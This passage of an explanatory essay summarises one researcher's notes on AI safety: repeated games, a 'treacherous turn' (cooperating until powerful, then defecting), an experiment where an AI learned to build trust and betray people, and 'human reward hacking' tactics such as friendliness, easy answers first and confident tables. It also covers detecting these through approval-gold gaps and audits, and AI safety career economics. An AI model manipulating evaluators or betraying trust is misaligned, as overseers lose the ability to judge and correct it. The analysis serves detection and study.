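If $p$ is 2.5, the AI must value the next round at least 0.8 times as much as the current one. If $p$ is 3 or more, no value of $\delta$ below 1 is enough, because the AI does at least as well under punishment as under cooperation. MacKinlay's hope for repeated games therefore depends on people keeping some way to make an AI worse off if it defects, such as control over electricity or the ability to switch it off.

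An AI that is becoming more powerful might cooperate while $p$ is low and defect once $p$ is high. Alignment researchers call this a treacherous turn. MacKinlay suggests that opponent shaping can model it as a single long-term strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, and that the extra term in Advantage Alignment captures the timing. But that term makes Bob kinder to Alice after a good history, so it discourages late betrayal. The motive for betrayal would have to come from somewhere else, such as a change in how much retaliation would harm him. MacKinlay leaves the full analysis for future work.

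He also doubts that agents in large groups can keep each other in check. If each of 1,000 agents models all the others separately, they need 999,000 models. He says in his conclusions that this quadratic growth "formally demonstrates" why reciprocity between pairs fails at scale. Earlier in the post, however, he explains that agents can share models during training, which makes the growth linear. His better argument is that each agent would need too much experience to learn how to reciprocate with everyone else. Laws, markets and social norms coordinate agents with less effort, so he wants people working on AI governance to design institutions for many agents as well as align individual ones.

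The Cooperative AI Foundation warns in *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that the technique can produce extortion as well as cooperation. MacKinlay cites a 2020 experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan as evidence that machines can do something similar to people. They recorded people making simple choices, such as which button to press, and trained a neural network to imitate how those people learned. A second AI then practised steering this network, which could play far more games than any volunteer. The second AI's tactics also worked on real people.

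One version of this AI had a selfish goal and learned to build trust and then betray it for profit. Another, whose goal was a fair outcome, guided players towards one. The AI sometimes gave up a reward so that players would not notice the pattern. The experiment is good evidence that practice on simulated people can teach an AI to manipulate real ones, at least in simple games. It did not use opponent shaping, and MacKinlay cautions against reading too much into the results, though he expects opponent shapers to be at least as effective.

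### Human reward hacking

MacKinlay uses the term "human reward hacking" for an AI winning a human evaluator's approval by influencing the evaluator instead of doing better work. In ordinary reward hacking, a model scores well on a measure without doing what its developers wanted, and it doesn't have to influence an evaluator to do so. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes one such measure, user ratings, as a stand-in for helpful conversation.

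Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger helped define reward hacking formally in 2022. They call a measure unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward, and they show that few measures meet this condition. Their definition compares two fixed reward functions, so it is harder to apply to a human evaluator, whose standard an AI can change.

*Learning and manipulating learning* deals with an AI that learns what to aim for while it works and can affect what it learns. In some situations, the AI earns the most reward by doing something worse by every standard it might end up with. Suppose an honest report would score 3 out of 10 for thoroughness and 9 for readability, and the reviewer cares about thoroughness. The AI instead takes some time away from the report to persuade the reviewer that readability matters more. The report then scores only 2 and 8, but the AI's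 reward is 8 instead of 3.

According to the notebook's front page, MacKinlay's page on human reward hacking describes how an assistant can steer an evaluator's learning through timing, rapport and presentation. It might give easy, checkable answers first, so that the evaluator stops checking before the doubtful ones come. It might be so friendly that marking it down feels rude, or it might put a guess in a neat table with a confident summary. None of these requires a plan to deceive, and training will strengthen such habits if evaluators reward them.

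The page proposes tracking an "approval–gold gap" to detect approval rising while correctness stagnates. "Gold" here means a trusted check of the right answer. The simplest version of the gap is the share of answers that evaluators approve minus the share that are correct. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions before and after further training:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65 | 65 |
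| Correct answers approved | 60 | 62 |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 | 23 |
| Total approved | 70 | 85 |
| Gap | 5 | 20 |

Approval has risen by 15 points with no gain in correctness. The number of wrong answers approved is also worth reporting, because the gap between approval and correctness would be zero if evaluators approved 20 wrong answers and rejected 20 correct ones.

The gap could grow even if the model has not influenced anyone, because the evaluators may have become tired or the questions harder to check. A developer could test for influence by showing the same answers to evaluators who have never dealt with the model. If they approve far fewer wrong answers, the earlier conversations probably affected the first group. If they approve just as many, the cause may be how the answers are presented.

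MacKinlay has sketched research along these lines. One proposal on the front page would use causal inference to work out how a user's views would have developed without the AI, and give users a dashboard showing gradual shifts in their preferences. Another would penalise models during training for manipulating evaluators without their consent, and calculate how often an overseer must audit them. In the simplest case, if a model gains 0.2 points per answer by manipulating and loses 4 points if caught, randomly auditing 5% of answers cancels the gain. The required rate would be higher if auditors missed some cases. Every audit also needs a correct answer for comparison, which is hardest to obtain for the work people most want AI to do.

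His page on AI persuasion covers the risk to oversight. In the summary, he writes that AIs can tailor persuasion to each person on a large scale, partly because they lack the signals that mark a human speaker as a member of a rival group. He adds that they can sway human auditors, including in debate, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges. Debate should help if a false claim is easier to attack than to defend, but much less if the judge rewards the more likeable debater.

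Another proposal would simulate attackers and defenders in a whole society where AI persuasion changes how easily beliefs spread. Such a model could compare defences, but its results would depend heavily on the level of AI persuasiveness assumed.

### Other alignment proposals

The notebook also lists alignment proposals that rely less on human judgment. MacKinlay does not rate them on the front page, so the objections below are not his.

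His page on agent foundations, the study of what goals and agency are in mathematical terms, describes QACI, a scheme for giving an AI a precisely defined goal without anyone having to write down human values. A person receives a question, stored as a block of data, and writes an answer. The AI must locate the question and answer in a mathematical description of the world, replace the question with a different one, and work out what the person would have answered. These hypothetical answers determine how the AI scores its possible actions. The goal is therefore a definite calculation, but nobody could carry it out in full, and an AI that identified the wrong block of data would pursue the wrong goal.

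Causal abstraction is a way to test explanations of what happens inside a model. Suppose a researcher thinks that a group of units in a language model records whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If so, switching those units from singular to plural should change the verb from "runs" to "run" without changing the rest of the sentence. MacKinlay's page covers a version in which a trained translator matches changes in the simple explanation to changes in the network. The translator needs limits, because a flexible enough one could make almost any explanation appear to fit.

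The page "Coincidences in computation" covers the computational no-coincidence conjecture, roughly the claim that if a system has a very unlikely property, there is a reason that a computer can check. In the neural network version, the property is that the output is negative for every input. A checking program receives the network and a string of advice, which serves as the explanation. For every network with the property, some advice must make the program accept, while for most random networks no advice may make it accept.

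This could matter for safety because developers cannot test every input. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about $10^{30}$ combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. If a negative output meant "do not take the dangerous action", a short explanation that a computer could check would be far more useful than testing. But the conjecture is only that such an explanation exists, and developers would still have to find it.

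## Automated work and the market for AI safety careers

MacKinlay's notes on the economics of AI cover how automation might affect work and how people find jobs in AI safety. On a page titled "Snowmobile or bicycle?", he contrasts tools whose methods people internalize with tools that replace a traditional practice. His examples in *Welcome to Dan's brain* are the abacus and the Arctic snowmobile. Practised abacus users often learn to calculate without one by picturing the beads. The snowmobile largely replaced dog teams in the Canadian Arctic in the late 1960s and did not make anyone better at driving dogs.

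Replacement can still bring new skills. Hoshang's *The Steel Dog in the Canadian Arctic* counts the fuel, tools, skills and knowledge that communities adopted with the snowmobile as parts of the technology. The communities exchanged one body of knowledge for another that depended on imported fuel and parts.

Steve Jobs called computers "bicycles for the mind". In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) start from that phrase and build a formal model of people who use cognitive tools to improve a task step by step. But a tool can make someone far more productive without teaching them anything, just as a cyclist is faster only while on the bicycle. To find out whether a coding assistant teaches its users anything, a researcher could let one group of programmers use it for a month, then take it away and compare them with a group who never had it.

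Automation can change a task instead of copying how a worker did it. MacKinlay's page "Legibility and automation" covers how computerisation depends on reframing a task, with tablet ordering and drink dispensers as examples. With these, a restaurant can employ fewer waiters long before anyone builds a robot that can carry a tray. Forecasts based only on whether a machine could do each part of a job may therefore underestimate how much of the job will disappear.

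Another of his pages, "Economics of cognitive and labour automation", describes open science giving way to private knowledge and "career-moats", advantages that competitors can't easily copy. One plausible mechanism, which the index summary doesn't give, is that if an AI can absorb a published method overnight and offer it to everyone, the method's inventor gains less by publishing it and more by keeping it secret. The same applies to data. A different page mentions a single hydrology datum that cost 700,000 Australian dollars, and whoever pays for such a measurement has a good reason not to share it.

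MacKinlay's notes also cover developments that push in the other direction, including communities that build generative models with consumer hardware and public datasets, and a 15-billion-parameter network trained across thousands of separate machines. These projects keep some knowledge public, but they may not keep up if the largest developers have strong returns to scale. MacKinlay tries to quantify those returns on his automation page.

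### Losing influence gradually

The page "AI disempowerment of humans", subtitled "Races to the bottom in human relevance", covers AI replacing people in labour, thought and culture, and how feedback loops and institutional lock-in make the change hard to reverse. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Unlike most AI catastrophe scenarios, it could happen without a sudden jump in capabilities or a coordinated betrayal by machines.

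The argument starts from the fact that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state needs workers to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders, and a company needs staff and customers. If companies replace most of their workers with AI, the state collects more of its revenue from those companies and less from wages, so it has more reason to listen to the companies. They can use their influence to weaken rules that slow automation, while AI-written news and entertainment make the change seem normal. Each step makes the next easier, even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants.

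MacKinlay's repeated games have the same weakness. Cooperation in them depends on people being able to make the other side worse off, for example by striking, and a strike can't hurt a company that has no workers.

However, people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work but are powerful voters in most democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it stayed one after the state came to depend less on taxing ordinary wages. Many other oil states are autocracies. This suggests that institutions can survive losing their economic basis if they are already strong, though voters in Norway still staff its army, courts and oil rigs.

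Some of MacKinlay's notes cover possible defences. One page describes the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that researchers tested in British group debates on Brexit and other divisive subjects. The page also proposes "fiduciary agents", AI advocates for individual users. Such an agent could help someone who has no time to read a 300-page planning proposal, but it would be less helpful if the company that trained it had an interest in the outcome.

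### Should Alice quit her job?

MacKinlay's most detailed work on labour markets concerns his own field. His essay "Advice to pivot into AI Safety is likely miscalibrated" models a career pivot, in which someone leaves a job to apply for roles at existing AI safety organisations. Career advisers, most prominently 80,000 Hours, encourage such moves. He argues that they can sincerely recommend a pivot that usually fails, and that nobody has the data to tell whether the failure rate is too high.

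His example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates about a tenth of her income and has saved enough to go six months without work. She would leave her job to search full time, and go back to it if she found nothing.

Let $c$ be the yearly cost of searching, including lost pay, and $r$ the number of applications she can make in a year. Each succeeds with probability $p$. A successful application gains her $S$ a year, which combines the change in her pay and donations with the value she places on the new job's impact. She discounts the future at a rate $\rho$, so a permanent gain of $S$ a year is worth $S/\rho$ today, or three years of gains if $\rho$ is one third.

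In a short time $dt$, Alice spends $c\,dt$ and has a probability $rp\,dt$ of winning something worth $S/\rho$. Searching is worthwhile if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

$$\frac{rpS}{\rho} > c, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > p^* = \frac{c\rho}{rS}$$

The size of her savings does not affect this threshold, because every week offers the same gamble at the same odds. It does affect how much she stands to gain or lose. With savings for $\ell$ years, the expected value of the whole attempt is

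$$\frac{1-e^{-(rp+\rho)\ell}}{rp+\rho}\left(\frac{rpS}{\rho}-c\right)$$

In MacKinlay's example, a failed six-month search costs Alice $25,000, so $c$ is $50,000. The new job would cost her $78,000 a year in lower pay and lost donations. For illustration, suppose she values its impact at $100,000 a year, which makes $S$ $22,000. Suppose also that she applies for 24 jobs a year and that $\rho$ is one third. Then

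$$p^* = \frac{50{,}000 \times \frac{1}{3}}{24 \times 22{,}000} \approx 3.2\%$$

At that rate, she has about a 32% chance of at least one offer in six months, which is just enough to break even on average. If each application had a 5% chance of success, her expected gain would be about $10,000, although she would still probably get no offer. At 1%, her expected loss would be about $15,000.

These results depend heavily on how she values impact, because $S$ is a small difference between two large numbers. If she values the job's impact at $90,000 instead of $100,000, the threshold rises to 5.8%, and at $80,000 it rises to 35%. If she values a dollar of impact or donations at two dollars of her own income, the threshold falls to 0.7%, and she breaks even on a search with a 92% chance of failure. Two sensible people with the same prospects could therefore make opposite choices.

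If she thinks automation will make the job pointless within about a year, $\rho$ is roughly 1 and the threshold is 9.5%. Someone who enters AI safety because time is short therefore needs better odds than someone who expects a long career in it, unless the urgency also makes the work more valuable.

### Crowded fields and exceptional candidates

A job search that is good for Alice may be bad for the field. To assess the effect on the field, MacKinlay counts only public benefits, not private wages. Each year, $K$ applicants compete for $N$ jobs, and employers hire the $N$ best. One more applicant might be better than someone they would otherwise have hired. But because the number of jobs is fixed, one more applicant also means one more failed search, during which somebody stops donating.

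Alice normally gives $18,000 a year, so her six-month search costs the public about $9,000. A better hire brings a gain every year, and at the same discount rate those gains are together worth three times the yearly amount. The field therefore benefits from another applicant if the expected gain is more than about $3,000 a year.

How quickly the gain falls depends on how rare exceptional candidates are. In the light-tailed case, MacKinlay assumes that potential impact follows an exponential distribution with mean $\mu$. An extra applicant then raises the expected impact of the hires by

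$$\frac{\mu N}{K+1}$$

and has a probability $N/(K+1)$ of being hired. Dividing the gain by the probability gives the applicant's counterfactual impact if hired, meaning the improvement on what would have happened without them. The answer is $\mu$, however many people apply. This is because an exponential distribution has no memory. Among candidates who are better than some standard, the average margin is always $\mu$, whether the standard is low or high.

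For the heavy-tailed case, he uses a Fréchet distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest. People who exceed a high standard do so by an average margin roughly proportional to that standard. More applicants raise the standard, so anyone who still gets a job probably outperforms the person they displaced by a wider margin. With shape parameter $\alpha$, counterfactual impact grows as $K^{1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 2, quadrupling the number of applicants doubles the impact.

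The following example has 24 jobs and an average potential impact of $50,000 a year in both cases, with $\alpha = 2$ for the heavy tail:

| Applicants | Chance of a job | Impact if hired, light tail | Impact if hired, heavy tail | Expected gain from applying, light tail | Expected gain from applying, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6% | $50,000 | $115,000 | $3,000 | $6,900 |
| 1,600 | 1.5% | $50,000 | $229,000 | $750 | $3,400 |
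| 6,400 | 0.4% | $50,000 | $458,000 | $190 | $1,700 |

The best pool size is about 400 applicants in the light-tailed case and about 2,100 in the heavy-tailed case. In a heavy-tailed field, crowding makes successful applicants more valuable, but it still lowers the value of applying, because the chance of getting a job falls faster than the impact rises.

This also changes Alice's calculation. With 65 applicants and a light tail, the average hire contributes about $100,000 a year, the value she used above. But if she is a typical applicant, her counterfactual impact is $50,000, which is less than the $78,000 she gives up. On these figures she should stay where she is, whatever her chance of getting a job.

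MacKinlay advises someone in her position to donate unless she has strong evidence that the field is heavy-tailed and that she is one of the exceptional people. If she keeps her current job and donates the $25,000 that the search would have cost, the public gains $34,000, including $9,000 of regular donations she would otherwise have missed. Getting an AI safety job would be worth about $150,000 to the public, assuming the person she displaces donates as much as she did. The search therefore does more good only if her overall chance of getting a job is above about 23%. He calls the benefit of donating guaranteed, partly because he measures impact in donated dollars, which a real charity can waste.

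### Are there too many applicants?

MacKinlay goes further and argues that heavy-tailed fields attract far too many applicants even if everyone accounts for the people they displace. In one case, the best applicant pool is about 11,600 people, but others keep joining until there are more than 178,000. He explains that this happens because one more application costs Alice about $690, while the field would be better off if people stopped applying once an extra applicant added less than $18,000 a year.

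This comparison is misleading because $690 is the cost of a single application, while $18,000 is the public's loss over a year of searching. Over six months, the search costs Alice $25,000 and the public $9,000. Because she bears the larger cost, she should give up before the field is overcrowded if she values impact as the public does and judges her chances correctly.

The model gets the opposite result because it uses the chance of success over a whole search as the chance for each application. With 24 jobs and 178,000 people, it gives each application a 24 in 178,000 chance. If everyone makes 12 applications in six months, the expected total is 288 offers for only 24 jobs.

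A field could still be overcrowded for simpler reasons. Applicants may overestimate their chances, forget that someone else would have done the job, or care more about doing the work themselves than about whether it gets done. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that applications are growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows 1.25-fold. If both trends lasted three years, applications per working researcher would triple. The field would be more crowded, but not necessarily overcrowded, because nobody knows whether the additional applicants include exceptional ones.

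### What the model leaves out

MacKinlay admits that applications are not independent. An employer who rejects Alice may have noticed a weakness that the next employer will notice too. Suppose there is an even chance that she is suitable, and that each application has a 6.4% chance of success if she is and no chance if she isn't. Her average chance is still 3.2%, the break-even rate. But after six rejections, the probability that she is suitable falls to about 40% and her average chance to 2.6%, so she should stop after three months instead of spending all her savings. This supports his advice to apply for a few jobs before resigning, because she would get the same information for much less money.

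He also assumes that employers can perfectly identify the best candidates, which he calls optimistic. This assumption matters most in the heavy-tailed case, where the benefit of a large pool comes from finding a few outstanding people. If employers chose at random, more applicants would bring no benefit. The assumption also conflicts with his argument that the cost of reading applications can be ignored because overwhelmed employers stop looking. An employer who reads only the first 200 of 2,000 applications will probably miss the best candidate.

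Other simplifications work in the opposite direction. The model treats a failed search as a pure loss, although someone who spends six months studying AI safety might use that knowledge in their old job. It also fixes the number of jobs, so it doesn't cover people who create jobs by starting organisations. MacKinlay says that founders need a different model, and that the problem is less serious for people early in their careers, who have less to lose.

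The most searching question came from a reader who earns money to donate it, but gives only to animal welfare charities. They considered animal welfare the most important cause, but thought they would be more useful in AI safety than in direct work for animals. They asked how the model could handle a career change that would mean less money for animal welfare and more work on AI safety.

MacKinlay replied that he had avoided the problem by converting all impact into dollars, which hides several subjective judgments. He thinks people have to compare causes when deciding how to spend limited time and money, but he isn't sure the values they assign mean much outside those decisions. Animal welfare and AI safety might rest on different moral systems. He also suggested a kind of trade in which people take jobs that suit them in causes they care less about, freeing others to do the same. He doubted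 that the market for these trades works well, because enthusiasm is hard to see and job boards carry little information.

He said his main lesson from the research was that he had not thought enough about who else would do a job. This seems right, and it does not depend on the dollar values. The reader could ask how much better they would be at an AI safety job than the person likely to do it otherwise, then judge whether that difference is worth the lost donations to animals.

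### Fixing the advice

MacKinlay blames the incentives of the organisations that advise and recruit people. They see the benefit of a larger pool but do not bear the burden of failed searches, so they may try to maximise applications instead of good matches. This is an example of Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. He considers it especially embarrassing for a field that studies how badly chosen targets go wrong.

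He thinks the most useful remedy would be for employers to publish how many people apply, get interviews and receive offers for each type of job and level of seniority. That would give Alice a starting point for estimating $p$. He also wants employers to tell rejected candidates roughly where they ranked, since a candidate in the top tenth has good reason to continue and one in the bottom half probably doesn't.

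Advisers could score their own predictions. MacKinlay suggests the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose an adviser tells 100 people that each has a 20% chance of a job, and five succeed. The adviser scores 0.07, while a prediction of 5% would have scored 0.0475. Even this simple record would reveal advice that is much too hopeful, provided that advisers find out what happened to the people who failed.

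MacKinlay recommends that individuals treat applying for a career-transition grant as a test. A successful application makes the search cheaper, and a rejection is a reason to keep one's job. He moved into AI safety after such a rejection, though partly by helping to start a journal, which is closer to the founder's route that his model leaves out.

Funders could also survey applicants about their costs, and employers could check whether larger applicant pools still lead to noticeably better hires. The second is hard to check, because if one hire in a thousand matters more than all the others, an organisation with 50 employees might see no sign of a heavy tail. MacKinlay also proposes pausing applications after a certain number, citing evidence that this can save applicants' time without much harm to the quality of matches. That suits a light-tailed field better, because in a heavy-tailed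 one the pause could exclude the candidate who matters most.

MacKinlay first published the essay as an unfinished draft, in which he suggested that the AI safety field might be oversubscribed. In the revised version, he says that the field is not definitely doing net harm, but has no feedback to prevent it from doing so. This conclusion is better because it depends on the missing data rather than on the disputed calculation of how many people will apply. One reader suspected that the amount of mathematics had kept others away. MacKinlay agreed that the essay contained a simpler post, and said he was trying to write it with a colleague.
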